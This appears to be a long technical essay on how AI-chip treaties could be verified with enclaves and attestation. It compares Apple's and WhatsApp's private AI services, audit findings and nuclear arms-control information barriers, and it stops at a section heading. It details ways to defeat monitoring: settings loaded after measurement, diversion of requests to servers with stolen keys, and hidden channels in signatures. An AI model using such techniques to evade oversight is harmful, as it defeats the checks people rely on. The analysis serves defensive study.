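In the H20 dispute, China was a customer worried about a chip on its own territory. Under a treaty it would also be a verifier, relying on American companies to certify reports from American data centres. A state in this position can reduce the rival vendor's role in several ways, but none of them reveals what the chip's circuits do.

A chip with secure boot runs only system software that its vendor has approved. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides could revoke the vendor's key and give the verifier the authority to approve this software instead. NVIDIA, for example, could then no longer issue firmware for the declared chips on its own.

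The prover would object if the verifier alone held the new key, because the verifier could approve firmware that copied the prover's model weights. Requiring both states to sign each release would prevent this, but security fixes would then have to wait for two rivals to agree. Processors need such fixes so often that the delays could matter.

The chip also has to support the change. Milan's boot ROM, for example, permanently contains the hash of an AMD public key. Even if a chip lets its owner revoke the vendor's key, the vendor designed the revocation circuit and could have made it accept a second, secret key.

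Attestation would need new keys as well, because the vendor may have copies of the old ones. The verifier would also need its own list of correct firmware hashes. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides could produce the list together by emulating a compliant start-up sequence, possibly inside an enclave. They acknowledge that an enclave is secure only on a system the verifier has other reasons to trust, so the disputed vendor's enclave would be unsuitable.

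### Signatures from two vendors

A verifier could instead require every report to carry two signatures, each certified by a vendor under a different government. A report from an American data centre might need signatures from an AMD processor and a Chinese chip in the same server. If the United States forced AMD to certify a false key, it would still lack the Chinese signature. The same rule would protect the United States when it inspected a Chinese data centre.

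The verifier must assume that the prover can coerce the vendor in the prover's country, so its protection depends entirely on the signature from its own country's vendor. In practice, each state would rely on its own vendor's chip inside its rival's data centre. The prover would have to let the verifier's chip observe its AI work, and could reasonably fear that the chip was a spying device. Either vendor could also block verification by refusing to certify replacement parts.

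A second chip's signature adds little assurance unless both chips monitor the same computation. TEE.fail showed that NVIDIA's check could be passed with processor and GPU reports from different computers, and a scheme in which a Chinese chip merely countersigned AMD's report would be just as easy to defeat.

For hardware that the verifier operates, Baker and colleagues suggest running the same computation on devices from different suppliers and comparing the results. This could reveal a backdoor that alters the result on only one device, but not one that secretly copies data without changing the result. Repeating all the work would also roughly double the computing required.

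### Home-made enclaves

A state can also avoid foreign vendors by using domestic ones. Baker and colleagues list Huawei among the AI chip designers that have built or announced some form of confidential computing. Hygon, a Chinese company that based its first server processors on a design licensed from AMD, sells processors that support encrypted virtual machines.

Using these chips would reduce China's exposure to an American kill switch. But when China was the prover, the American verifier would rely on attestation keys from a company under Chinese jurisdiction. American chips in American data centres create the same problem for a Chinese verifier. A domestic chip therefore mainly reassures its home state, and even that state must trust the designers, the factory and any foreign technology in the design. Hygon, for example, would need to check whether flaws in the original AMD design had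 carried over to its own processors.

A treaty may have to deal with this arrangement whether or not it is a good one. James reports that domestic chips already dominate the Chinese market, and a ban on Blackwell sales would give Chinese companies another reason to buy them. A verification system that worked only with NVIDIA's attestation would then miss much of China's computing power.

### Identity from physical variations

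The remaining option would remove the vendor's role in creating a chip's secret key. Gloria Z mentions physically unclonable functions, which derive a chip's identity from tiny manufacturing differences. For instance, when some kinds of memory power on, each cell tends to settle at 0 or 1 depending on slight differences between its transistors. The pattern differs from chip to chip but stays nearly the same each time a given chip powers on. After correcting the few cells that change, the chip can turn the pattern into a secret key.

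Inspectors could watch a chip generate its private key, then record the matching public key. The vendor would then have no root seed to store or leak.

The vendor still designs the circuit that reads the pattern, and could make it ignore the pattern and return a number the vendor already knows, or send the key out through a hidden channel. Even a circuit without such backdoors would not protect the key while the chip was using it. TEE.fail took Intel's key from memory traffic during signing, so the attack would have worked no matter how the chip had generated that key.

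## Private AI services that go beyond the standard threat model

Chip makers exclude physical attacks from their security promises, but a company that builds a service on their chips can add its own defences. Apple and Meta have done this for AI features on phones. When a request needs a model too large for the phone, the phone sends private messages or documents to a data centre, and both companies promise that even their own staff cannot read them. To keep that promise, they have to defend the servers against their own administrators and technicians, so their problem is closer to a treaty verifier's than an ordinary cloud service's is.

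Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the service of that name, which handles requests from iPhones, iPads and Macs. Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last revised October 2026) describes the system behind WhatsApp's message summaries and writing suggestions. Like the hospital in the first example, the user's device in both systems checks an attestation report, looks for the measurement in a public log of approved software, and encrypts the request so that only the attested server can read it.

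| | Apple's Private Cloud Compute | WhatsApp's Private Processing |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Apple's own; since 2026 also Intel and NVIDIA chips at Google Cloud | AMD processors and NVIDIA H100 GPUs |
| Checks on servers | Images of components, a tamper switch, an outside observer | Standard data-centre security and a public list of authorised machines |
| Log of approved software | A cryptographic log that exposes deletions | A simple log kept by the internet company Cloudflare |
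| What outsiders can examine | Every software image and some source code | Program files, for eligible researchers |
| Physical attack | Covers a skilled attacker with access to a server | Covers it, mainly through several partial defences |
| Hostile chip vendor | Apple makes the original chips itself | Covers a vendor acting alone, but not one working with Meta's staff |

### Inspecting servers before use

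Apple's threat model includes an attacker who can reach a server and has the skill to extract data while the server processes it. The defence starts at the factory, where Apple lists each server's components and takes high-resolution images of them before sealing the case and activating a tamper switch. When the server reaches the data centre, several Apple teams check it again using independent records, and an outside observer monitors the process. The server receives a certificate for its keys only after these checks. The keys depend on a secret inside a separate security processor that Apple calls the Secure Enclave. Phones send nothing to a server without a valid certificate. The accounting firm Ernst & Young examined Apple's controls over this process for the year to April 2026, according to a report published by Apple (2026).

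Treaty inspectors could copy most of this procedure. Apple thinks it is sufficient because attacking many servers would cost too much and would probably be discovered. Inspectors could not rely on those reasons, because a prover owns the servers, employs the people who check them and can take as long as it likes.

Apple's original design also closes a gap in confidential virtual machines, which let the operator of an ordinary server start a second virtual machine beside the attested one. On Apple's servers, all code must carry Apple's signature and an approval for that particular server, and the attestation covers all of it, so a hidden program would change the report. The operator could still restart the server with different signed software while no phone was using it. Phones would refuse to connect, but nobody would record how long the server spent on other work, so a treaty would still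 need repeated attestation.

This advantage may not survive Apple's move into other companies' data centres. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) describes the new servers as combining NVIDIA's confidential computing, Intel's TDX and a Google security chip called Titan. Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* reports that the core security model is unchanged. But TDX doesn't measure the hypervisor, so something else, perhaps Titan, would have to show what else the server was running. The TEE.fail and DDRop attacks both defeated TDX. Users also now have to trust Intel, NVIDIA and Google as well as Apple.

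Running Apple's private AI on Google Cloud separates the company that writes the software from the company that owns the building. Fierce Network's *Apple tries to prove trust is portable with Google Cloud private AI* quotes Apple as saying it keeps "complete control" over the software while Google hosts it. The separation helps phone users because some ways of cheating would require the two companies to cooperate. It does little for a foreign verifier when both companies answer to the same government.

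Meta's service runs entirely on chips bought from other companies. Its white paper lists encrypted main memory, standard data-centre security and routing that makes it hard to target a particular user as defences against physical attack. Meta acknowledges that NVLink traffic between Hopper GPUs is unencrypted, but treats the risk as somewhat reduced by the link's speed and the lack of commercial equipment for recording the traffic. That is a weak defence against a state, which can build its own recording equipment.

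Meta considers a malicious insider and a malicious supplier separately, and puts "collusion with our hardware vendors" out of scope. A company can reasonably assume that AMD will not conspire with one of the company's technicians, but a government with authority over both could order them to cooperate.

### Public logs and published software

A public log stops an operator from secretly giving one victim a malicious version of the software. The phone accepts only measurements in the log, so the operator would have to publish that version where researchers could find it.

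Apple's log is append-only, and removing an entry would be detectable. According to a footnote in Meta's white paper, Cloudflare's log lacks the usual tree of hashes that lets outsiders confirm that nobody has rewritten the log, so Meta's users depend on Cloudflare's honesty. Two rival states would want a log in which tampering is detectable, with each state keeping its own copy.

The timing of publication would have to change more, because a treaty verifier would need to read the software before it ran. Apple promises to publish software within 90 days of logging it. Meta usually releases program files when it updates the service, but may hold back a version containing an undisclosed security fix, typically for up to 90 days. This is a sensible compromise for a messaging service, since the log preserves the evidence and researchers can expose a bad version later. But in 90 days, the 10,000-chip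 data centre in the earlier example could pass 10^24 operations about 78 times.

Meta keeps its models and system prompts private but logs their hashes. A treaty could use the same arrangement, because a logged hash is a cryptographic commitment, a short string that fixes the model without revealing it. The prover could later submit the model for testing, and the verifier could confirm that it matched the one in service. However, Gloria Z warns that two different models could have the same hash if the scheme leaves out the order of a model's values, perhaps to hide its architecture. For example, the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 make one matrix when read by rows and another when read by columns, so a hash of the bare list would be the same for both, even though the two matrices give different results.

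Both companies also pay outsiders to find flaws. Apple offers rewards from $50,000 to $1 million and has released source code for key components, according to SecurityWeek's *Apple Opens Private Cloud Compute for Public Security Inspection*. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that a researcher received $150,000 for finding a path traversal in Private Cloud Compute, a bug that lets an attacker reach files outside the folder a program should use. Rewards like these would help a treaty too, although an intelligence service that found such a flaw might prefer to keep it secret.

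### Hiding who sent a request

Apple and Meta both try to prevent an attacker who controls a few servers from steering a particular person's requests to those servers. The phone presents a credential that shows it may use the service but doesn't identify its owner, and it sends the request through another company's relay, which hides the phone's internet address. Apple's phones also encrypt each request so that only a small set of servers can read it. If a service has 1,000 servers and each request can be read by ten chosen at random, an attacker who has compromised one server can read at most about 1 per cent of requests, and can't choose whose.

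Anonymous routing protects users from an attacker who has compromised only a few servers, but a prover could compromise every server it owns. The routing would still help a verifier hide its test requests. If these arrived through the same relay as everyone else's, the prover could not easily recognise them and send only those to the approved model. The verifier would also need a second channel that reaches each registered server by name, because anonymous requests cannot show that every server has answered.

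Meta has already relaxed its version for some features. Once the system has chosen a server, requests may travel to it directly and reveal the phone's IP address. Meta then relies on random server selection, limits on retries and a minimum pool of servers.

### Settings that the measurement misses

Meta hired the security company Trail of Bits to look for weaknesses in WhatsApp's Private Processing before launch. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes four weeks of work by six consultants, who had the source code and access to running machines. They found 28 issues, eight of high severity. Meta fully resolved 16, partly resolved four, and left eight minor ones unresolved.

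The main lesson was about data loaded into the enclave after the processor had measured it. WhatsApp's virtual machines loaded a file of environment variables, which are settings that programs read when they start. One such setting, LD_PRELOAD, makes Linux load extra code into a program. According to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), a malicious employee could have used it to add code that copied every message to another server. The attestation report would still have been valid, because the measured software had not changed.

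The same mistake would be worse in a declared data centre. Suppose an approved program reads two settings after launch, one naming the model to load and one switching the log on or off:

| Settings supplied after launch | What happens | Measurement in the report |
|---|---|---|
| MODEL=approved, LOG=on | The approved model runs and the log records it | 6E20 |
| MODEL=other, LOG=on | A different model runs | 6E20 |
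| MODEL=approved, LOG=off | The approved model runs without a record | 6E20 |

The prover can do this without a stolen key or an interposer. Meta fixed the environment variable problem by allowing only harmless characters and rejecting dangerous names such as LD_PRELOAD. That would not stop "MODEL=other", which looks harmless. A verifier would have to require the measurement to include every setting that affects which model runs or what the log records. Meta's software now does something similar for models, checking them against logged hashes before loading them.

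A second gap of this kind involved ACPI tables, which describe the hardware to the operating system. The hypervisor supplies these tables, and the measurement did not include them. A hostile hypervisor could have added a fake device to the tables, and the virtual machine would have let that device read and write protected memory. Meta's new bootloader verifies the tables, so tampering with them now changes the measurement.

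The phone's checks had two other flaws. The phone accepted the firmware version stated in the attestation report without comparing it with AMD's certificate for the chip's key, which it now does. The report also contained no random number from the phone, so someone who broke into an enclave once could have saved its report and connection keys and impersonated it indefinitely from anywhere.

At the time of the audit, the machines running the language models did not check NVIDIA's GPU attestation. Meta's white paper now describes a start-up check that shuts down the virtual machine if the check fails. Hess and colleagues had recommended a separate review of that system once Meta finished it. They did not attempt physical attacks or examine AMD's or NVIDIA's firmware.

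Trail of Bits regards these as implementation mistakes rather than a failure of enclaves in general, and expects other companies to repeat them. That view seems fair for a company that wants the mistakes found, but in treaty verification a prover might leave one in on purpose.

Even a complete measurement doesn't prevent leaks that the approved code permits. WhatsApp's assistant, for example, sends web search terms out of the enclave unencrypted. Meta limits each prompt to five searches of 100 characters each, but those 500 characters could easily hold one of a verifier's secret test questions. The verifier would therefore want web search turned off and that setting included in the measurement.

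### Which machine is answering

The phone's checks originally accepted a report from any genuine AMD chip running the right software. Hess and colleagues pointed out that this made the service only as safe as the weakest such chip, which could be one an attacker had bought and opened at home. They recommended that Meta document who had held each processor, confirm that every enrolled processor was in its custody and in a production server, and add tamper-evident protection to the machines. In the longer term, they wanted outsiders to be able to verify the physical security too.

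Meta now publishes the identities of its authorised machines in the transparency log. This resembles the certificate log suggested earlier for AMD's keys, except that the operator publishes the entries. The list helps protect against an outsider who uses their own chip to impersonate one of Meta's machines. In a treaty, however, the operator is the suspect, and its own list shows only the machines it chose to name. Inspectors would have to match the entries to real servers, and a chip's identity would still not reveal whether someone had later moved it to another building.

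Muhammad Usama Sardar's team tested seven binding methods and found that none prevents a diversion attack, so knowing which machine signed the report doesn't establish where the data goes. According to SC Media, the affected systems include WhatsApp's Private Processing and Edgeless Systems' Contrast, and the flaw arises because the protocol focuses on the integrity of the software instead of the server's location.

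Suppose a verifier wants to send secret test questions to server A, which inspectors have examined and sealed. The prover has a second server, B, in a laboratory. B runs the same approved software, but the prover has extracted its keys.

If the verifier checks only the software, the prover can pass a request meant for server A to server B. B returns a genuine report with the right measurement and the verifier's own random number, so the report is valid and new. The prover also reads the questions the verifier sends. Server A can run anything, and B could answer for a hundred other servers in the same way.

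If the verifier also requires A's identity in the report, B can no longer answer alone. But in a diversion attack, the verifier could check A's report and then encrypt the questions for B. To prevent this, the verifier has to know that the key it is encrypting with belongs to A and has never left A.

Apple's original design suggests one way to ensure that only the inspected server can read the verifier's questions. Apple's phones encrypt requests with public keys that received certificates only after the server passed inspection. If treaty inspectors similarly recorded a public key for server A, the verifier could encrypt all its questions with that key. The prover would then gain nothing by diverting a question to server B unless it had also extracted A's private key. Seals and guards would still have to protect A itself from attack.

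SC Media reports that a working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force is adding formal verification, meaning mathematical proofs about a protocol's behaviour, to its standards for attested connections. A proof could rule out diversion under stated assumptions, which would still include that the chip maker is honest.

### Building treaty verification on commercial products

Gloria Z wrote in June 2026, during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that treaty verification could grow out of services like these. A phone that opens a private session already does most of what a treaty verifier would do, and a company could let an inspector make the same requests of all its servers. The approved software could then also, for example, pass every prompt through a safety filter, record how much computing each job used, and add a summary to a tamper-evident log at regular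 intervals. The inspector would check the software that handles the data without reading anyone's conversations.

This approach is attractive because companies would pay for much of the work to meet customers' demand for privacy. That demand seems to be growing. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026) reports that Meta plans to use Private Processing for Side Chat, a feature that lets people consult its AI privately within a WhatsApp conversation. Some by-products are directly useful to a verifier. Meta's white paper describes exporting coarse readings of GPU use, memory, temperature and power from its confidential machines, which is close to what a verifier needs to judge how busy a chip is.

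Gloria Z also objects to the plan because a company gains a lot from making its service private but little from making it withstand the most extreme adversaries. Inconvenient checks then decay as staff postpone updates, ignore revoked keys, or leave in place a signature check that no longer verifies anything. An adversary would look for these lapses first. The WhatsApp audit supports this worry. The missing random number and the unchecked firmware version were both lapses of this kind, in a system that a large company had designed specifically to resist its own staff.

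One commercial reason to prepare for attacks by states is that they may try to steal AI models. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) cites a RAND report that defines five levels of security for model weights. For the top two, which are meant to withstand state-backed thieves, RAND strongly recommends enclaves with protection against physical attack, encryption keys generated inside them, and code audited and signed in advance. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that the owner of a dangerous model may want to deny its own staff direct access to the weights from the start of training.

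If AI companies bought hardware to that standard, treaty verification could use it to protect the prover's secrets much better, and to provide some protection against individual employees of the prover. It would help less against the prover as a whole, because a company worried about foreign thieves can trust its own guards, its own list of approved software and its government's influence over the chip maker, but a foreign verifier can't trust any of these.

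Completeness has no obvious customer either. A WhatsApp user needs to know that one server handles a message properly, and has no reason to care what Meta's other servers do. Gloria Z lists completeness and the vendor's root key among the problems with no settled design. Reproducible software and open chip designs are easier problems, with known solutions that someone has to pay for. Commercial demand is more likely to help with these. OpenTitan and Caliptra, two open designs for security hardware, are early examples.

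Some privacy advocates doubt that enclaves are adequate even for messaging. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, an article for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) are less concerned about AI features that run entirely on the phone, but question whether enclaves on a company's servers solve the problem for other features. *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, dkg's post introducing an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, describes the foundations of confidential cloud computing as shaky, especially against an adversary as powerful as the operator itself, Meta.

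This criticism is stronger for a treaty, where the operator has a state's resources and may want to defeat the enclave. A verifier that needs to know what a rival's data centre is doing cannot use the critics' preferred remedy of keeping the AI on the user's own device. The closest equivalent would be to rerun a sample of the declared work on hardware that the verifier has its own reasons to trust.

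## Shared measuring equipment in nuclear arms control

Rival states were looking for hardware they could both trust long before AI chips existed. A nuclear inspector needs readings from an instrument on the territory of the state being checked, and that state will not accept an instrument that could spy on it. In arms control, the prover is called the host, and the verifier is called the inspector or monitor. These instruments are far simpler than a GPU server, but the two sides have still found it hard to agree on them.

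### Seismic sensors for a test ban

In an early case, a proposed ban on underground nuclear tests, the United States would have buried seismometers in the Soviet Union. An instrument deep in a borehole is hard to reach without disturbing it, but its data would have left over lines that the Soviet Union controlled. After testing a bomb, the Soviet Union could have replaced the seismic recording with one from a quiet day.

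Encrypting the sensor's data would prevent the host country from forging it, but no host would agree to let a foreign instrument send secret messages from its soil. The host had to be able to read everything the sensor sent without being able to forge any of it.

Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, summed up nearly two decades of work on this problem in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988). The possible schemes compare as follows:

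| What the sensor sends | Can the host read it? | Can the host forge it? | Can the monitor forge it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted data | No | No | Yes |
| Readable data plus a check code made with the monitor's secret key | All but the code | No | Yes |
| Readable data plus a digital signature made with the monitor's key | Yes | No | Yes |
| Readable data signed with both sides' keys | Yes | No | No |

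With a digital signature, the sensor signs the data using a private key and the host checks the signature using the matching public key. The host can therefore read the data, but the monitor installed the private key and may have kept a copy. The monitor could then forge data showing an explosion, and a neutral state judging the dispute couldn't tell who was lying. Simmons solved this by chaining together two or more authentication channels, so that each party contributes one and has to trust only its own. A forgery would then need every party's cooperation. The earlier idea of requiring signatures from both an American and a Chinese chip works the same way.

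Signatures can also carry hidden messages. Many signature methods use a fresh random number each time, so the same recording has many valid signatures. A rigged sensor could sign the recording repeatedly until the last bit of the signature matched a secret bit, which takes two attempts on average. The signature would still pass the host's check. Simmons called this a subliminal channel. He came across it in connection with a plan to move American missiles among 1,000 silos, where Soviet sensors were meant to reveal how many silos were full but not which ones. Ten hidden bits have 1,024 possible values, enough to identify any one of the silos.

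A receiver who knows the signing key can get much more hidden data from each signature, because it can calculate the signature's random number, which can itself be the message. AMD's attestation reports use ECDSA signatures with a 384-bit random number, so malicious firmware could hide up to 48 bytes in each report for someone who held the chip's key. Leaking a trillion-byte model this way would take about 21 billion reports, but a 32-byte encryption key would fit in one. A prover could reasonably insist on a signature method that allows only one valid signature per message, so that the choice of signature can't carry hidden data.

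Simmons concluded that a "complete technical solution" was available, but he had assumed that the sensor itself was trustworthy and that the parties could cheat only when handling its data. This assumption is easier to accept for a seismometer, whose readings the host is allowed to see, than for an instrument that measures a warhead.

### The information barrier

A gamma-ray detector placed near a warhead records how many rays arrive at each energy. A weapons designer could use this spectrum to work out what the warhead contains and how the contents are arranged, so the host can't let an inspector see the spectrum. An information barrier is a system that analyses the secret measurement and displays only a pass or a fail.

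*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) sets out what each side needs from a shared measuring device. The host must be confident that the device leaks nothing, even when it malfunctions. The inspector must be confident that its light reflects a real measurement and that the host has no hidden way to change the result. Arms controllers call the host's checks certification and the inspector's checks authentication.

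In the attribute approach, one of two ways to determine whether an object passes, the device tests for agreed properties. Yan and Glaser, in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, describe a Russian-built prototype that checked whether an object contained plutonium, whether there was more than 2 kg of it, and whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1. Plutonium that met these criteria could pass even if it had never been in a warhead.

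With the template approach, the device compares the object with a recording of a warhead known to be genuine, perhaps one that inspectors picked at random from a deployed missile. This is harder to fool, but someone has to store the secret recording between inspections. The recording can be small; Sandia's template system, TRIS, needs only 16 numbers (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020, *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*).

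As with the H20 chip, testing the equipment can't rule out a hidden function. Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, a set of Sandia slides, uses the term "hidden switch" for a function that alters the results only in real use. Russian inspectors recognized the problem when they visited the United States in the early 2000s. Their hosts showed them a green light as confirmation that weapon components were real. According to Glaser in Princeton Engineering's *Pac-Man-era microchip could help gobble up nuclear warheads* (2019), one inspector replied that the test proved only that the Americans had a green LED connected to a battery.

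### The UK-Norway exercises

In 2007 Britain and Norway began designing an information barrier to learn whether a nuclear-armed state and a state without nuclear weapons could build one they both trusted. They tested two prototypes in June 2009 at a mock dismantlement site in Norway, with Norway playing the nuclear-armed host and Britain the inspector (UK-Norway Initiative, 2010). The first prototype was designed to detect cobalt-60, a stand-in for weapons material.

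Norway and the United Kingdom swapped roles in December 2010 for an exercise at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. Their 2015 paper, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative*, describes how the host, for security reasons, withheld the building plans and would not explain how the warhead containers were made. Without this information, the inspectors couldn't judge whether the host might be able to fool the radiation detector, and they never found a suitable inspection strategy. Even a perfect detector would not have solved this problem, which lay in the detector's surroundings.

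The second device measured real plutonium to check whether its ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 was above an agreed threshold. The team tried it in 2012 at Dounreay in Scotland on samples of hundreds of grams, improved the analysis, and tested it again in 2014 on internationally recognised standard samples. They also wrote the software in both the high-level language Ada and assembly code, which is much closer to what the processor executes, to find out which version would be easier to authenticate.

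Norway and the United Kingdom describe their shared measuring equipment as a research tool that would be difficult to use in a real inspection. They recommend that the parties design such equipment jointly from the first specification, including the data it collects and all its hardware and software. Chip makers, however, finished designing commercial enclaves before any treaty partner could comment.

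### Processors from the 1970s

Kütt and Glaser observe that few projects delivered the simplicity that nearly all of them had promised. The British and Norwegian device used a modern 8-bit microcontroller, but others used much more complex computers. One American system of the 2000s ran Windows XP, and an earlier prototype by Glaser's group at Princeton ran Linux on an 866 MHz chip.

Their own answer was to build an information barrier around an Apple IIe, a home computer of the early 1980s. Its processor, the 6502, dates from the 1970s and has 4,237 transistors. They had two reasons for choosing it:

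- A chip with so little capacity leaves hardly any room for a hidden program, and enthusiasts have photographed the 6502, drawn its complete circuit and rebuilt it from separate transistors.
- Nobody in the 1970s could plausibly have planted a flaw to defeat an inspection device that did not yet exist, and kept it undiscovered ever since.

Two added circuit boards power a standard gamma-ray detector and digitise its pulses. The program takes up about 4,000 bytes. It records 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two to three minutes at a typical rate, and sorts them into 12 broad energy bands. For each band, it squares the difference between the object's count and the template's, divides by the template's count, and adds the results. If the template has 100 counts in a band and the object gives 110, the band contributes 1 to the total, but if the object gives 150, it contributes 25. An object fails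 if its total exceeds an agreed limit.

To test the device, Kütt and Glaser used a cobalt-60 source to represent the genuine warhead and added a weak caesium-137 source to represent a fake. They measured each 150 times, and the two sets of totals clearly differed. They did not use a warhead or any plutonium.

An old design doesn't guarantee that a particular chip is safe. Manufacturers still produce the 6502, and a cheat could put a modern chip with hidden functions inside an old-looking package. Kütt and Glaser planned to look for such substitutes by imaging chips with a high-resolution X-ray microscope and comparing them with the known circuit, or by confirming where and when each part was made. The Apple also runs stored software, which both sides would have to check before every use.

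### Using one unit and dismantling another

A side that can't inspect a device without damaging it can ask for several copies and choose at random which to use and which to take apart. If an inspector brings ten units, one of which contains a hidden transmitter, the two sides can draw one by lot for the measurement and let the host dismantle the other nine. The host then has a nine in ten chance of finding the transmitter, and otherwise the rigged unit is used. If the inspector rigged two units, the host would be certain to open at least one of them.

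If the host can open only three of the remaining nine, the transmitter still goes into use 10 per cent of the time, but the host finds it 30 per cent of the time. In the other 60 per cent, it sits unnoticed in a spare. Even so, the cheat is three times as likely to be caught as to succeed, which may deter a covert adversary.

Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, describe a version in which the inspecting side supplies *n* copies of the equipment and the host destroys all but two, which the sides then use interchangeably. They put the chance of an undetected substitution at 2/[*n*(*n* − 1)], or about 2.2 per cent for ten copies. This is the chance that, if two units are rigged, those two survive. If cheating requires only one rigged unit, the chance that it survives is 2/*n*, or 20 per cent for ten copies. Reducing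 that chance to 1 per cent would require 200 copies.

All these figures assume that whoever dismantles a rigged unit will recognise that it is rigged. If the laboratory spots the transmitter only half the time, the 90 per cent in the first example falls to 45. Random selection also does not help against a hidden function that the designer built into every unit, unless the laboratory can find it by examining a single one. Comparing the units would not reveal it, because they would all match.

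Tolk notes that nobody can apply the procedure to a unit after it has measured a sensitive item, because the host will not let the unit leave. The draw must therefore come before the measurement, and seals must protect the chosen unit in between. Tolk also recommends "blind buys", in which a party purchases parts anonymously so that an adversary doesn't know which ones to tamper with.

### How far three decades of failure extend

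Some proposals for AI verification cite this history as a reason not to rely on any chip that both sides must trust. They argue that after three decades of work, there is still no accepted way to prove that electronics are free of hidden functions.

Researchers tend to cite Yan and Glaser's 2015 review, *Nuclear Warhead Verification*, on this subject. Kowitt and colleagues cite it when they write that current techniques cannot confirm the absence of undeclared logic among millions of tiny transistors. An earlier conference version of the review is more restrained, calling hidden trapdoors and side channels "serious obstacles" to adopting information barriers. Kütt and Glaser make the strongest statement, that thirty years of research had produced no viable system, which they define as one that a host would allow near classified items and whose result an inspector would believe.

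Rival states have accepted each other's electronics for easier jobs than processing warhead secrets. Under New START, the US-Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, inspectors could use neutron detectors connected to commercial counters. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports that an inspecting side that brought its own equipment sent it 30 days ahead. The host could spend eight hours examining and partly disassembling the equipment with the inspector present, and kept it in a host-controlled facility between uses. When Sandia built a new set of detectors, Russia inspected them for 30 days before approving them, according to Sandia Lab News.

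Neither side had proved that the counters were free of tampering. Inspectors mostly checked that the detectors responded to a test source, and did little or no testing of the counter's software for tampering. Both governments could accept this because the detectors only counted neutrons, mainly to confirm that certain objects on missiles and bombers were not nuclear. A neutron count reveals much less than a spectrum.

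*Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes* (2010) describes a danger of accepting equipment on these terms. The paper is by specialists in defeating security devices, who often find measures, including in nuclear safeguards, that look protective but do little against a determined adversary. They accept some of this security theatre, but object when people mistake it for security.

#### Newer attempts

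Vavrek and colleagues still call authentication an open problem. They propose that the inspector run an instrument through a secret series of random settings before handing it to the host, then repeat the series when the instrument comes back. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, someone has probably tampered with the instrument.

In one trial, Vavrek and colleagues played a dishonest host and altered a software library so that it added 10 per cent to the radiation count between 2 and 3 pm, the hour of the supposed inspection. The main program was unchanged, so checking its hash would not have revealed the alteration, as with the settings that WhatsApp's enclaves loaded after measurement. The measurement was repeated 100 times with random settings, including the time of day, and 38 results were wrong enough to raise an alarm. The researchers acknowledge that they would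 have missed an attack that activated only in the presence of weapons-grade material, because they tested with caesium.

Kowitt and colleagues built an information barrier that uses no software. It has about 500 separate components, each around a centimetre across and of a kind anyone can buy, so a suspicious party can X-ray or cut open every one. The instrument fires neutrons at an object and counts those that arrive within two agreed time windows. Uranium-235 absorbs neutrons strongly in one window and not in the other, and the display shows only the two counts. The full signal passes through just 15 of the components.

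They tested it on highly enriched uranium, representing a genuine warhead part, and on depleted uranium, representing a fake. The ratio between the two counts was 0.372 for the enriched uranium and 0.482 for the depleted uranium, a gap of six standard deviations. They have not yet tested plutonium or a fake made of the right material in the wrong shape. They also leave open how the parties would authenticate the detector, the neutron source and the cables, and acknowledge that someone could still substitute a malicious component during manufacture or shipping.

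Another group avoided electronic detectors. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) reports experiments on a scheme by Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston in which the host preloads each detector with the complement of the count it should record. The host preloads 700 counts where a genuine warhead would add 300, and 550 where it would add 450. A genuine warhead then brings every detector to 1,000, and the inspector learns nothing else. To stop the host from preparing detectors to suit a fake, the inspector chooses at random which set of preloaded detectors is used with the reference warhead and which with the object under test.

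These newer designs reduce what anyone has to trust, but none of them offers a way to show that a complex chip is trustworthy, so the pessimistic claim still holds on that point.

### Where AI chips differ

An NVIDIA H100 has 80 billion transistors, about 19 million times as many as a 6502. Nobody could check each one the way Kütt and Glaser propose, and researchers are still working out how to image even a sample of a modern chip well enough to compare it with its design. An AI chip also has no equivalent of the 15 components that Kowitt and colleagues isolated, since the model's weights and data pass through most of the GPU.

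The prover can't replace the chips with simpler ones either, because it bought them for their speed. The Apple needs about 50 microseconds to process one gamma ray. In that time, a GPU performing 10^15 operations a second completes 50 billion. A 6502 executes at most 500,000 instructions a second, so even if each instruction could reproduce a GPU operation, the chip would need more than 60 years to recompute one second of a GPU's work.

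Sandia made fewer than 24 sets of its New START detectors, whereas the example data centre has 10,000 GPUs, but the sample needed to find tampering depends mostly on the share of chips altered rather than the total number. If the prover had altered 100 of the 10,000, a random sample of 300 to take apart would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Laboratory time is the bottleneck. If the laboratory needed a week for each chip and examined them one at a time, the sample would take almost six years.

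Dismantling would also have to happen before the chip had held any secrets or after the prover was sure that none remained. A warhead detector works for a few minutes in front of both parties and then returns to storage, whereas an AI chip handles valuable data every day for years and receives new firmware. A clean laboratory result is therefore soon weak evidence about the chips still running.

The nuclear approach fits better if the GPU is the object being inspected, like the warhead, and a separate, much simpler device does the measuring. This device could count, hash or sign the data passing in and out of the GPU without running the model. It would still have to keep up with a data centre's network, so a 6502 processor would be too slow, but it could have a fixed function and no software to update. The two states could try to agree on one design, or each could install its own and compare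 the results.

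## Commercial enclaves inside an inspected and guarded data centre

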